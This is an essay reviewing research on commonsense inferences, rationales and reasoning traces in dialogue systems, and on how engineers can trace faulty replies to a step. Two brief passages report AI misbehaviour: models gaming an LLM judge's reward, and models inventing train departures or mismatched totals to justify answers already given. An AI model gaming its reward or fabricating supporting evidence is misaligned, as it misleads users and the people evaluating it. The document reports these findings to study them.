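TBS and DOCTOR both leave one model to decide at once what is true and what is worth mentioning. In the florist's conversation it may be true that the husband feels tired, that he wants to please his wife and that he will need a vase, but a good reply can't cover everything. Finch and Choi (2025), in *Leveraging Explicit Reasoning for Inference Integration in Commonsense-Augmented Dialogue Models*, gave the choice its own step. Their system, ConvoSense-E, works like this:

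1. A small model trained for the purpose writes inferences of ten types, including the likely cause of the last turn, what the speaker wants and what will happen next. It writes five for each type, and a program keeps one of each so that the ten overlap as little as possible.
2. GPT-3.5 reads the history and the ten inferences and picks the one that would make the best reply.
3. GPT-3.5 writes a reply from the history and the chosen inference, with ten examples of how to use an inference of that type.

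Most of the inferences start with a phrase such as "I think the Speaker is", so that GPT-3.5 treats them as guesses. The researchers tried picking more than one inference, but the replies became long-winded.

The comparison system, ConvoSense-I, gives all ten inferences to GPT-3.5 and relies on it to ignore the irrelevant ones. For each of 100 short dialogues from the *Reflect, Not Reflex* dataset, three workers compared the two systems' replies. Overall, workers preferred ConvoSense-E by 63.7% to 36.3%. Even if the three votes on each dialogue count as only one, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the preference is probably real. The result was closer on naturalness, at 55.3% to 44.7%.

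Choosing an inference explicitly may not be the only reason ConvoSense-E won. Its prompt instructs GPT-3.5 to answer all of the other speaker's questions before bringing in the inference, and the prompt for ConvoSense-I does not. ConvoSense-E also had ten examples of the type of inference it had to use, while ConvoSense-I had one of each type. A cleaner test would keep ConvoSense-E's second prompt fixed and replace the chosen inference with one picked at random.

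Both versions beat GPT-3.5 with no inferences, ConvoSense-E by 84.3% to 15.7% and ConvoSense-I by 70.3% to 29.7%. But the version without inferences also had no example replies, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of inferences from the value of good examples.

In their written explanations, workers often praised ConvoSense-E's replies for being supportive, specific and detailed. In one dialogue, somebody has thrown Jan out of the house for bothering the dog. The reply with DOCTOR says this isn't a good reason to kick someone out. The reply with ConvoSense-E expresses sympathy, says that a home should be a safe place for everyone and asks how the dog is doing. Most people would prefer the second reply, but the first is blunt and contains no commonsense error.

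Some dialogue systems still use inferences from a separate model. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation*, published in 2026, uses COMET to supply five types of inference about a conversation, then feeds them to a model that predicts the speaker's emotion and writes the reply.

### How DOCTOR's advantage disappeared

Finch and Choi also tested DOCTOR, using the model and prompt that Chae and colleagues had released. It lost to every system it was compared with, including plain GPT-3.5. Workers preferred plain GPT-3.5's replies by 80.7% to 19.3% on quality and by 72% to 28% on naturalness. DOCTOR had previously won the naturalness comparison by 67% to 33%.

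Finch and Choi suspected that their prompt for the plain version was better than the earlier one. They compared the two prompts without rationales, and theirs won by 61.3% to 38.7%. That supports their explanation, but the margin looks too small to account for the whole reversal. Suppose that odds multiply from one comparison to the next. The new prompt beats the old one at odds of about 1.6 to 1 and DOCTOR at about 4.2 to 1, so the old prompt should beat DOCTOR at about 4.2 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 2.6 to 1, or 73% of the time. Nobody ran that comparison, and real preferences only roughly follow such a rule, but the estimate suggests that DOCTOR would have lost even to the prompt it once beat.

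At least two other things had changed. Finch and Choi used a version of GPT-3.5 from early 2024, which may have needed less help. They also tested on dialogues from a dataset that DOCTOR had not trained on, whereas DailyDialog had supplied part of its training data. Chae and colleagues had also tested on the unseen dataset, where DOCTOR was slightly ahead, but they used only automatic scores that count words shared with the human reply.

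A rationale that helps one model can therefore worsen the replies of a better one, especially when a much smaller model wrote the rationale. ConvoSense-E may now have this problem, since its inferences come from a small model and its results all come from GPT-3.5. Finch and Choi also tried Llama 2, which did poorly. Anyone who adds an inference step to a current system should compare it with the same system without the step, using the best prompt they can write for the latter, and repeat the comparison whenever the model changes.

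### Rewarding a model for what it thinks

Reasoning models learned to write long traces mainly through reinforcement learning. The model tries several answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring is straightforward in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but a conversation has no answer key, so the result depends heavily on what the reward measures.

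In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) tested two rewards for predicting the next turn in DailyDialog conversations. They tested each reward with and without thinking, using the same 3-billion-parameter model. The first reward was an LLM judge's score for how similar the model's turn was in meaning to the real one and how much of the real turn's information it included. The second was the log-probability that the model gave to the real human turn.

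The second reward needs some mathematics when the model thinks first. The researchers treat the thought Z as a latent variable, so the probability of the reply is a sum over possible thoughts, as it was over written inferences in TBS. That sum is hard to train on directly, so they use a lower bound:

log P(R|H) = log Σ P(Z|H) P(R|H,Z) ≥ Σ P(Z|H) log P(R|H,Z)

The first of the two invented flower-shop models generates the thought about love 60% of the time and the one about the kitchen 40% of the time. It suggests red roses with probability 0.5 after the first thought and 0.1 after the second. If the real florist suggested red roses, the left side is log 0.34 ≈ −1.08 and the right side is 0.6 × log 0.5 + 0.4 × log 0.1 ≈ −1.34.

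Training raises the right side in two ways. It makes the real reply more likely after whatever thought the model wrote, and it makes the better thoughts more common without anyone having to label them as good or bad. The thought about love scores log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, above the average of −1.34, so the model will write it more often. The thought about the kitchen scores −2.30, so it becomes rarer.

The second model from that example, which suggests roses with probability 0.34 whatever it has written, gets the same score for both thoughts. Training then favours neither, and the thoughts can come to say anything. So this reward favours useful thoughts where the reply depends on them, but it doesn't force the reply to depend on them.

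The results were far apart:

| Training | Thinks first | Average log-probability of the real turn | How often people preferred it to the real turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Imitating human turns | No | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability reward | Yes | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| LLM judge's reward | No | −4.4 | Never |
| LLM judge's reward | Yes | −10.2 | Never |

When the model doesn't think first, training on the log-probability is ordinary imitation. The models trained on the judge's scores learned to raise those scores by writing long, fussy turns that repeated what the other person had just said and sometimes put alternative answers in brackets. Thinking helped raise the score to about 1.8 out of 2, compared with about 1.4 without it, while the thinking model's turns became less and less like anything a person would say.

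With the log-probability reward, thinking made the real turns easier to predict. If the figures are averages per token, as their size suggests, the typical probability of a token rose from about 18% to 29%. People's preferences are weaker evidence because two annotators judged only 100 turns from each model, so the 2.5-point lead over imitation is five judgments out of 200.

The researchers also give examples in which the thinking model's replies made more sense. In one, a sick child is talking to their mother. The model trained by imitation has the mother suggest that the child maybe go to the doctor, as if a child would go alone. The thinking model has her call the doctor and stay at home. The first reply is the kind of commonsense error a builder wants to remove, but two hand-picked examples can't show how often such errors happen.

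Judge-based rewards can work better than this. The judge in that study was as small as the model it was judging, and the tricks that worked on it were less effective on Claude Opus 4.5. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a judge with 397 billion parameters to train a model with 8 billion. The judge compared a person's real message with the model's version and rated which was more likely to be real. The researchers capped the reward because, in early trials, the model had learned to write messages that the judge rated as more likely to be human than the real ones.

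In chats with AI assistants, people picked this model's message over the real user's 57% of the time. The figure was 50% for a model rewarded for matching the content of the real message. The LLM judge also preferred both models to one trained with a log-probability reward, which seems to contradict Gandhi and colleagues. However, Wang and colleagues left out the part of the method that trains the model directly on the human reply, because training was more stable without it, so their result is evidence against a reduced version of the method. All their models thought before writing, so the study doesn't show whether thinking helped.

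These studies trained models to talk like people, but most chatbots are supposed to be useful. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models to think before answering ordinary user requests, with a reward from a model that predicts which answers people prefer. On three chat benchmarks, the thinking models scored 3 to 8 points higher on average than matching models trained to answer directly. Here thinking did help with a learned reward, perhaps because the reward model was stronger and because longer, more thorough answers really are better for many requests. The benchmarks cover general requests and don't count commonsense errors.

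Simply having a model reason before it replies doesn't help much. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) tested 17 models and found that asking for reasoning first tended to lower performance on four of six role-playing benchmarks, partly because the replies became stiff and formal. In *JaleesBench* (2026), which rates AI assistants as spiritual companions, turning on the thinking mode of three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, left their scores almost unchanged. The models didn't recognise what kind of help the person needed, so they spent the extra thinking on the wrong problem.

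Turning on thinking does not always make a model's inferences more accurate. *PerSo* (2026) uses question answering, not reply writing, to test how well models understand people in persuasion scenarios. With thinking on, the largest Qwen-3.5 model tested identified 48.75% of emotions correctly, up from 41%, but a smaller version's accuracy on people's intentions fell from 73.75% to 66.5%.

In nearly all this work, models learn from reconstructed thoughts. Wang and colleagues, for example, started by training on traces that a language model had written to explain messages it could already see. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a simulated user's private thoughts on real users' own reports of why they sent each message and how they felt about the assistant's last answer. Such reports can be wrong too, but they at least come from the person who wrote the message. A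 florist could similarly ask the staff why they suggested roses, and train on their answers.

### What each design leaves open to inspection

An engineer with access to the logs would find quite different things in them:

| Design | What the log contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TBS | One or more short statements before each reply | The alternatives, and whether the reply used the statement |
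| DOCTOR | Three questions and answers from a separate model | What the model that wrote the reply did with them |
| ConvoSense-I | Ten inferences | Which of the ten mattered |
| ConvoSense-E | Ten inferences, the one chosen, and the reply | Why that one was chosen, and what else GPT-3.5 knew |
| Reasoning model | A long trace in free form | Any list of inferences, unless someone extracts it |

ConvoSense-E has the most useful log because it keeps the inferences that it rejected. If the husband gets a silly reply, an engineer can check whether a sensible inference was among the ten. With TBS, the engineer can't tell whether the model failed to generate an inference or rejected it. Each ConvoSense-E reply requires two calls to a large model, plus a smaller model to write the inferences. The ten inference types cover only social knowledge, so the log is unlikely to contain the fact that cut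 roses wilt.

DOCTOR is less informative but easy to experiment on. Its rationale is ordinary text that one model passes to another, so an engineer can edit it without changing either model. The same is true of the chosen inference in ConvoSense-E. In TBS the same model writes both the knowledge and the reply, but an engineer can still stop it after it writes the knowledge, change a sentence and let it continue.

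In each of these designs, the model that writes the reply also sees the full history, so it can draw inferences from it without recording them. A strong model probably does this more often because it relies less on the written inferences. For example, GPT-3.5 didn't need a written statement to infer that a dog might be upset.

A reasoning trace may catch some of those unrecorded inferences, since the same model writes the trace and the reply, and the trace has room for anything. But the usual rewards don't require the model to include them. Bhaskar and colleagues score only the final answer, so a muddled or irrelevant trace isn't penalized if the answer is good. They also started from simulated traces, which they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write before each answer because Google doesn't give outsiders access to the model's actual reasoning. A builder who rents a model with hidden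 reasoning has the same problem, and may do better to ask for a short list of inferences as a separate step, since the builder can then read and change the list before it is used to write the reply.

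## Using the stated inferences to locate a failure

When a reply makes no sense, the inferences in the log can show an engineer roughly where things went wrong. Suppose the florist's system tells the husband that his bouquet will still be fresh next summer. The cause might be a false belief about cut flowers, a true belief about rose bushes, or a missing one. The system may even have written that cut roses wilt and then ignored it. These faults need different repairs, and four questions, asked in order, separate them:

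1. Is the stated inference true? "Cut roses last for a year" is false, so the engineer should look at whatever taught the model to write it.
2. Does it fit this conversation? "Roses flower again every summer" is true of a bush in the garden, but the husband is buying a bouquet.
3. Was it the right inference to select? "His wife will be pleased" may be true and relevant, but it doesn't help to answer a question about how long the flowers will last.
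4. Does the reply use it? If the log says that cut roses wilt and the reply promises a fresh bouquet next summer, the fault is probably in the step that writes the reply.

The order matters because there is little point in asking whether a false statement was the best one to choose. But some replies have more than one fault, so it is better to answer all four questions than to stop at the first "no". Annotators should judge truth before they see the dialogue and fit before they see the reply, because a silly reply can make a sensible inference look unreasonable.

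### Faulty replies from Think-Before-Speaking

Zhou and colleagues published some of TBS's worse replies alongside the knowledge it had generated for them. In one example, a person in a hunting shack sees something moving in the woods and grabs a gun. TBS generates "move is related to change" and replies, "Did you change your mind?"

The statement is loosely true, since moving house is a change, but it doesn't fit here because "moving" means that something is walking among the trees. The reply then goes from change in general to the idiom of changing one's mind, although nobody had made a decision. TBS probably learned the link between moving and change from its training data. Hard matching ignored word meanings, so a conversation about moving house could teach the model a link that it later applied to the woods. The engineer should start with the matching program.

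In another dialogue, a performer tells the audience that they made this the most special performance ever. TBS generates the inference "happy is related to special" and replies that it is always nice to see "a happy couple". The inference is true enough and relevant, and the reply uses the word "happy", but nothing in the log mentions a couple. The system needed the inference that a performer who thanks "all of you" is talking to a crowd, and it didn't state that. Perhaps "couple" followed "happy" because the two words often go together. The log isn't enough to confirm this, but it is enough to show that correcting the stated inference wouldn't help.

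A third person describes finding out that their now ex-wife was cheating. TBS writes that man is related to young, that "young is a man", and that man is related to woman. It then continues in the person's voice, saying they were so angry and hurt that they thought they would be physically ill. The reply uses none of the three statements, and it is a good reply. An engineer who searched the logs for nonsense would flag this turn even though the conversation contains no error.

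Ignoring a true inference is more harmful. Zhou and colleagues also tested a system that got its knowledge from COMET. In one example, a speaker tells a friend that they are moving out of state for a new job. COMET supplies the clumsy but true inference that getting a new job causes work. The system ignores the inference and replies, "I'm so sorry! I hope you are able to get a new job!"

| Dialogue | True? | Fits? | Right one selected? | Used? |
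|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement in the woods | Loosely | No | No | Yes, in the wrong sense |
| Happy couple | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cheating wife | Partly | No | No | No, and the reply is fine |
| New job (COMET) | Yes | Yes | Good enough | No |

TBS also replied to the news about the job, after writing that job is related to work and pay is related to job. The paper prints two replies to that same history and knowledge. One asks whether the new employer will pay a lot, and the other asks how long the person will be working there. Only the first uses the statement about pay, so an engineer has to check whether each reply uses the statements, even when the statements haven't changed.

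### What the percentages leave open

Workers rated about 86% of TBS's knowledge sensible, 86% relevant and 77% used. The share that was all three could be anywhere from about 49% to 77%.

The best case is that all the nonsensical and irrelevant statements are among the 23% that went unused. The worst case is that no statement has more than one fault, so that 14% + 14% + 23% = 51% of them fail somewhere. If the three properties are independent, the shares multiply:

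highest possible share with all three = min(0.86, 0.86, 0.77) = 77%

lowest possible share = 0.86 + 0.86 + 0.77 − 2 = 49%

share if independent = 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.77 ≈ 57%

The examples don't show which is closer. The faults coincide in the dialogue about the cheating wife, as in the best case, but in the woods dialogue the reply used a statement that didn't fit. None of the percentages measures selection, either.

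To find out whether false inferences lead to faulty replies, annotators should record all four answers and the verdict on the reply in one row for each turn. They should label some good replies in the same way. Suppose they check 200 faulty replies and find that 28 of them, or 14%, followed nonsense. About 14% of all of TBS's statements are nonsense, so this result wouldn't suggest that nonsense caused the faults. If 80 of the faulty replies followed nonsense and only 20 out of 200 good ones did, false inferences would be a much more likely cause.

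### Replacing one part with a correct one

Even a strong association doesn't prove that the inference caused the error, since a confusing conversation could produce both a bad inference and a bad reply. An engineer can test whether it did by correcting one part of the system and leaving the rest unchanged. ConvoSense-E suits this test because it writes ten inferences, selects one and writes the reply in separate steps.

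Suppose the system makes the mistake about the bouquet in 15 of 20 reruns. A person then picks the best of the ten inferences, and the reply-writing step runs another 20 times. If the mistake appears in only two of those runs, the selection step caused most of the failures. If none of the ten is suitable, the person writes a correct inference instead. A big improvement then suggests the fault is in the step that generates inferences, while no improvement suggests it is in the step that writes the reply.

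The reruns are necessary because Finch and Choi ran GPT-3.5 with some randomness, so one good reply could be luck. The unmodified system needs reruns too, because the engineer picked its original reply for being bad, and it will often do better the next time without any change. Two faults can also hide each other. If the system chooses a poor inference and its reply writer would have ignored a good one, correcting either part alone changes little, so the engineer has to correct both.

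The substitute must not give away the reply, because the model may simply copy it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on 150 commonsense questions, though in question answering rather than dialogue. The model answered 82% correctly when it had a sound chain of reasoning that ended in the answer. When the answer stated in the chain conflicted with the reasoning, accuracy fell to 10%, about what the model scored with no chain. Corrupting the supporting step just before the answer made no difference, so the model was mostly copying the last thing it read.

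For the bouquet, a fair substitute is "cut roses wilt within two weeks" rather than "tell him the roses won't last until summer". DOCTOR's rationales are awkward to test this way because the third answer is nearly a guess at the reply, so correcting it more or less means writing the reply.

Finch and Choi's comparison of ConvoSense-I with DOCTOR comes close to replacing only one part of the system. In both, GPT-3.5 decides which inferences to use, and people preferred the quality of ConvoSense-I's replies by 89.7% to 10.3%. Finch and Choi attribute this preference to the source of the inferences. But the two systems also had different prompts, and a better prompt alone had improved plain GPT-3.5's replies. The inferences probably helped, though this comparison doesn't show how much.

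They also split ConvoSense-E's results by the type of inference it had selected. Replies did best when they used an inference about what the speaker is like or what will happen next. Four types did worst, especially against ConvoSense-I:

- what caused the last turn
- what the last turn depends on
- what the speaker wants
- how the listener, whose part the system plays, feels

Finch and Choi suggest that GPT-3.5 is worse at reasoning with these types of inference. Another possibility is that such inferences make duller conversation. People usually know why they did something and what they want, so they gain little from hearing it back, while a prediction gives them something new to talk about.

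These results only suggest where to look. The 100 dialogues covered ten types, an average of ten dialogues per type. GPT-3.5 also selected the type, and it may have selected causes in dialogues where any reply would have been difficult. To compare types properly, an engineer would have to make the system reply to each dialogue once with each type.

### When the inferences are good and the reply isn't

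Huang, Zhao and Gao (2025), in *SI-Bench*, scored inferences and replies separately. They took 312 real conversations from a Chinese social networking app, each ending in a tricky message such as a hint, a sarcastic remark or a test of commitment. Eight models wrote an analysis of the other person and a plan for the reply, then the reply itself. They also wrote a direct reply without the analysis. A graduate student with a background in psychology did the same tasks as the human expert, and three annotators scored everything 0, 5 or 10. These are the average scores of the best model and the expert:

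| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| The other person's motivation | 8.04 | 5.68 |
| What caused it | 8.01 | 5.41 |
| The other person's emotional attitude | 9.06 | 6.99 |
| Aim of the reply | 8.22 | 7.68 |
| Strategy for the reply | 6.99 | 7.11 |
| Reply after the analysis | 5.73 | 6.13 |
| Direct reply | 5.94 | 6.40 |

The model scored well above the expert on understanding the other person and slightly below on what to say. Its lead in understanding is partly due to thoroughness, since a correct but superficial analysis scored only 5 and the models wrote longer, more detailed analyses than the expert, who may have understood the situation just as well. The expert was also a single graduate student, which is weak evidence about human experts in general. Even so, a model can evidently score highly on its inferences and still write a mediocre reply, so a team that checks only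 the rationales will miss some failures.

Writing the analysis first didn't help much. In direct comparisons, annotators preferred the reply that followed the analysis only 31 to 49% of the time, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning consistently makes replies worse, but their average scores fell for five models and rose for three, including GPT-4o, which went from 4.54 to 5.07. Annotators had to pick a winner even when two replies had the same score, so many of the losses may have been narrow.

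In a conversation about whether to have a call, a model's analysis recommended shifting the topic. The reply that followed did so abruptly and scored 0. The direct reply scored 10 by shifting the topic as a person might, from negotiating over the call to light companionship. An annotator who records only that the first reply "used" the stated inference would miss that it did so too literally, so the log also needs space to note how the reply used it.

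Huang and colleagues also removed one part of the analysis at a time and scored the new replies to samples of 100 dialogues. Doubao 1.5 Pro's analyses of motivation had averaged 2.63 out of 10, and removing them raised the score for its replies from 4.32 to 5.91. Its strategies had scored 6.25, and removing them lowered the reply score to 3.41. This is what one would expect if bad inferences hurt replies and good ones help. But Qwen 2.5 Max did worse whichever of the five parts was removed, so the engineer has to repeat the test for each model.

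### Explanations that come after the answer

All four questions assume that the inference came before the reply. The order is easy to get wrong when both appear in the same message. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) tested eight models on 800 travel problems, each given both as an isolated task and as the last question in a conversation with a travel assistant that had already looked up the trains, hotels or restaurants. Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated tasks and much lower in conversation.

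In conversation, several models tended to give the answer first and justify it afterwards. Command A quoted £780 for a hotel stay and then listed rooms for £240 and £600, which come to £840. In another conversation it quoted £1,024, listed items that add up to £1,188, and gave the total as £1,024. Qwen3 30B gave a train frequency of every 30 minutes when the trains ran every hour, then listed departures that did not exist to match.

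The model had already written "every 30 minutes" when it invented the departures in its explanation, so correcting them would not change the answer. An engineer who asked whether the stated departures were true would find the invented ones and might blame them for the wrong answer. Before applying the four questions, the engineer should therefore check whether the answer or the explanation came first.

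Sometimes the faulty inference does come first. Qwen3 4B noted that a museum and a restaurant were both in the east of Cambridge and concluded that neither was south of the other. This mistake in everyday spatial reasoning is visible in the text. The model had the coordinates of both places but relied on the district name instead.

Comparing isolated and conversational questions is also a useful test for other errors. If the florist's system predicts that a bouquet will last until summer, the engineer can ask it separately how long cut roses last. A correct answer means that the model can supply the fact and that something in the conversation interfered. Kartáč and colleagues traced much of the drop in scores to spreading the user's requests over several turns. Scores rose when they merged the requests into a single message. Telling the models to take more time over questions that needed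 reasoning helped some of them, but a large gap remained.

Most of these tasks involve arithmetic, timetables or maps, so the gap may differ in size for motives and feelings. The models also answered without a separate reasoning trace. Kartáč and colleagues say reasoning models would be an obvious remedy, but consider them too slow and expensive for this kind of service.

### Finding the bad step in a long trace

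When a system does produce a reasoning trace, the engineer has to find the faulty step before asking anything about it. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, read the reasoning behind wrong answers on three theory-of-mind benchmarks, which test whether a model can infer what people believe, want or feel. They found five recurring types of error. These come from multiple-choice question answering, but all of them could occur in the flower shop:

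| Type of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence grounding | The trace relies on something that the context doesn't support | It is their anniversary (nobody said so) |
| State tracking | It loses track of what happened or who saw it | His wife heard him order the roses (she had already left) |
| Perspective attribution | It confuses what the system knows with what someone else knows | He knows that the tulips are sold out (only the system does) |
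| Discourse misinterpretation | It takes a joke or a claim as a fact | He wants a thousand roses (he was joking) |
| Commonsense and causal | It applies a familiar story that doesn't fit | He is buying flowers, so he must have done something wrong |

In most of the examples, the inference doesn't fit the conversation. Some men do buy flowers to apologise, so a checker who looks only at whether an inference is generally true would accept the last one. The same inference would also explain the reply in an earlier example, which expresses hope that the wife will forgive her husband. Gong and colleagues don't report how often each type of error occurred, so a builder can use their list to label errors but not to predict which will be most common.

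Gong and colleagues also found that long traces led to wrong answers more often. On the hardest benchmark, o3's accuracy fell from 0.838 at its lowest reasoning effort to 0.693 at its highest, and DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered in traces of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. They take this as a sign that too much thinking reduces accuracy. But where they could, they capped outputs at 2,048 tokens, or about 8,000 characters of English, so some of those errors may come from traces that were cut off before reaching an answer. Stopping the reasoning early and making the model answer improved the results, which fits either explanation. A very long trace is still a good place to start looking for errors, as long as the engineer first checks that it is finished.

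The models also had trouble with lists of options. When the researchers removed the answer options, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 0.549 to 0.691 because it worked the problem out instead of searching for ways to justify the options. In ConvoSense-E, a model also chooses from a list. If it keeps choosing badly, an engineer could ask it for the most useful inference before showing it the ten candidates.

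Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool called ReasonDiag that searches traces for errors automatically. It works in several stages:

1. A program splits the trace into sentences, and a language model labels each one by its role, such as planning, recalling a fact or checking earlier work.
2. The language model sets aside sentences that make no checkable claim, such as "Let us consider this approach".
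3. For each remaining sentence, it identifies the earlier sentences that serve as premises.
4. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence about each factual claim.
5. The language model translates the other steps into formal logic, and a solver called Z3 checks whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

The user then sees the whole trace as a row of dots, with errors in red and arcs linking each error to the later steps that depend on it. A second diagram groups the steps into sections and shows which premises led to which conclusions. Clicking a red dot shows the evidence against that step.

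The links can reveal isolated false statements, and they can also show how a guess came to be treated as fact. In one trace about a baseball player's record, a user followed the red path back from the answer to a statistic that the model had introduced with "I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the figure as a fact, although the model had found no new evidence for it. A dialogue system could likewise come to treat a guess about why somebody is upset as a fact.

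Chen and colleagues tested the checker on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. It found about 80% of the errors, compared with 66% for GPT-5 with a simple prompt. However, only about 31% of the checker's flags were correct, compared with 43% for GPT-5. The researchers chose this balance because they reasoned that a person can dismiss a false alarm but may never notice an unflagged error. About 44% of the false alarms came from propagation, in which the checker misjudged an early step and then flagged later steps that relied on it, so it makes sense to check the earliest red dot first.

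Sixteen people who tried ReasonDiag gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. Nobody measured whether they found more errors than they would have by reading the plain trace, so the rating is evidence only that they liked the tool.

The method would need changes to work on everyday conversation. The solver flags any step that relies on an unstated assumption, and commonsense reasoning consists largely of unstated assumptions. It would flag "He is buying flowers for his wife, so he may want something romantic" because the premises don't include the assumption that people give romantic presents to their wives. The fact checker also flags a claim when it finds no sources, and few websites will have information on whether this particular customer is embarrassed. Chen and colleagues tested the method on problems with checkable answers and say that it has not been validated in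 open-ended settings.

The links in the diagram also need to be read with some caution, because they show which sentences a language model judged to be premises of others, not which sentences influenced the answer.

### When the rationale causes the error

Asking for a rationale can turn a good reply into a bad one. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) documented this in *Focus on Your Question!*, using multiple-choice commonsense questions and mainly Llama 2, now a very old model. In what they called "Toxic CoT" (chain of thought), the model answers correctly when asked directly but incorrectly after writing out its reasoning.

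They describe two main ways this happens. In "rationale drift", a failure of selection, the reasoning is true but not relevant to the question. Asked what kind of status the bald eagle is given, the model correctly answered "protection" when it answered directly. When it wrote a rationale first, it explained that the eagle is a symbol of America and chose "America". In "answer drift", a failure of use, the reasoning is sound but the answer doesn't follow from it. The model wrote that people use metal to make tools and machines, but then chose "metal fabrication shop" over "instruments".

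These cases made up 37% of Llama 2's errors after reasoning, averaged over five sets of questions. Its overall accuracy was 59.8% without reasoning and 60.4% with it. Reasoning therefore changed about 15% of all answers from right to wrong, and slightly more from wrong to right. A builder who looked only at the overall accuracy would conclude that reasoning had almost no effect.

Some of the correct direct answers that turned wrong after reasoning were probably lucky guesses, though. Llama 2 was right only about 60% of the time, and some of the tests offer just two options, so it must have guessed many of its correct direct answers. If the answers with and without reasoning were independent, about 60% of the errors after reasoning would still be on questions the model had got right directly, well above the observed 37%. A single correct answer that turns wrong is therefore weak evidence against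 the rationale.

Li and colleagues have better evidence from inside the model. When the reasoning drifted, less information from the question reached it through the model's attention layers, which carry information between words. Putting the question after the reasoning instead of before it raised average accuracy from 60.4% to 63.7%, which suggests that the model had been making too little use of the question. In a dialogue system, the equivalent is to put the rationale before the dialogue history, as DOCTOR does, or to repeat the user's last message just before the reply.

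For a particular faulty reply, the engineer should run the same dialogue history perhaps 20 times with a rationale and 20 times without. If the error turns up in 12 replies with the rationale and 2 without it, the rationale step is making the error more likely, even if every sentence in the rationale is true. A rationale can also prevent an error. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, a person said their cat had run away and they still hoped she would come back. The model trained to reply directly asked where she had gone, which the person had already answered. The model that thought first offered sympathy and mentioned its own cat.

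With current models, the engineer also has to check that replies meant to have no rationale really have none. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open-weight models to answer questions without showing any working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. For the most accurate of the 36 models in the study, the measured benefit of reasoning was 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked not to reason, and 16.0 points over the answers the researchers forced it to give immediately. Flagship models no longer let users turn reasoning off. A builder who uses one can still compare replies with and without the written list of inferences, but the model will have done some reasoning before giving either.

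## Testing whether a stated inference changed the reply

Rerunning a dialogue without its rationale can show that generating a rationale makes a particular reply more likely, but not that the stated inference influenced the reply in the way the rationale describes. Zhou and colleagues used two pieces of evidence to argue that the knowledge Think-Before-Speaking (TBS) generates before its reply provides "a faithful explanation of the response intent".

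Two pieces of evidence suggest that TBS uses the knowledge it states. Annotators judged that 77% of the knowledge was used, but this measures only how well the two texts fit together. Replies also got significantly worse on four dimensions when TBS received knowledge from a randomly chosen dialogue, so TBS doesn't simply ignore the knowledge. But suppose the florist's system receives "a goalkeeper is part of a football team" instead of "a rose is a symbol of love". A worse reply supports the claim that TBS uses its stated knowledge only if the reply got worse because it lost the link between roses and love. It may instead have got worse because the new sentence pulls the conversation towards football, or because TBS rarely saw such a mismatch in training.

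A system may depend on the sentence about roses without using the reason it gives. If hard matching mainly taught TBS to copy words, TBS would suggest red roses just as readily after reading "a rose is a symbol of mourning", because the word "rose" would have influenced the reply and the link to love would not. To find out whether the system uses the reason or only the words, a tester has to change the logic of the sentence and keep its words.

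### The CEDAR probe

Zhou and colleagues built CEDAR, a test of this kind for the dialogue models of 2021. It uses the explanations described earlier, such as the one about finding a buyer for the house. They took 300 dialogues from each of four collections and generated five candidate causes for the last turn of each dialogue: an event, an emotion, a location, a possession and an attribute. Three annotators checked whether each of the 6,000 candidates was relevant, plausible and more than a repeat of an earlier turn. All three agreed that 1,560 of them (26%) met all these criteria. Emotions passed most often (33%) and locations least often (13%).

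The researchers then corrupted each valid explanation in one of six ways. The first three break the logic, and the others break the English too:

| Corruption | "I found a buyer for the house causes I am so happy" becomes |
|---|---|
| Swapped | I am so happy causes I found a buyer for the house |
| Negated | I found a buyer for the house does not cause I am so happy |
| Invalid | I am in a house causes I am so happy |
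| Shuffled | buyer so found am causes I happy house I a the for |
| Dropped (30% of words) | I found a the house causes am happy |
| Reversed | happy so am I causes house the for buyer a found I |

With E for the valid explanation and E′ for the corrupted one, CEDAR makes two comparisons:

P(R|E,H) > P(R|E′,H)

P(E|H,R) > P(E′|H,R)

The first asks whether the valid explanation makes the reply more likely than the corrupted one does. The second continues the conversation with "why" and asks whether the model is more likely to give the valid explanation. The first is closer to a test of a pre-reply rationale, and the second to a test of a post-hoc explanation. A model that guesses at random will get half the pairs right. These are the ranges for five models across the four collections, before any extra training:

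| | Broken logic | Broken English |
|---|---|---|
| Models, probability of the reply | 46–64% | 36–87% |
| Models, probability of the explanation | 39–60% | 50–97% |
| People | 90–100% | 100% |

The human scores are a little inflated because the researchers had already discarded every explanation that the annotators disagreed about. They also tested people on only 5% of the dialogues, which is at most 60.

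The researchers also measured how far apart the two probabilities were, as a difference in loss per token. For DialoGPT, the model on which TBS was built, the difference with broken logic was at most 0.03. Over a reply of ten tokens that comes to

e^(10 × 0.03) = e^0.3 ≈ 1.35

so the reply was only about 1.35 times as likely after a valid explanation as after an illogical one. Broken English affected the same model far more. There the difference reached 0.40 per token, which makes a ten-token reply about 55 times as likely after the valid explanation. Another model, BART-base, had a difference of 0.19 with broken logic in one collection, or about 6.7 times over ten tokens, but it still preferred the wrong version in 40% of those pairs.

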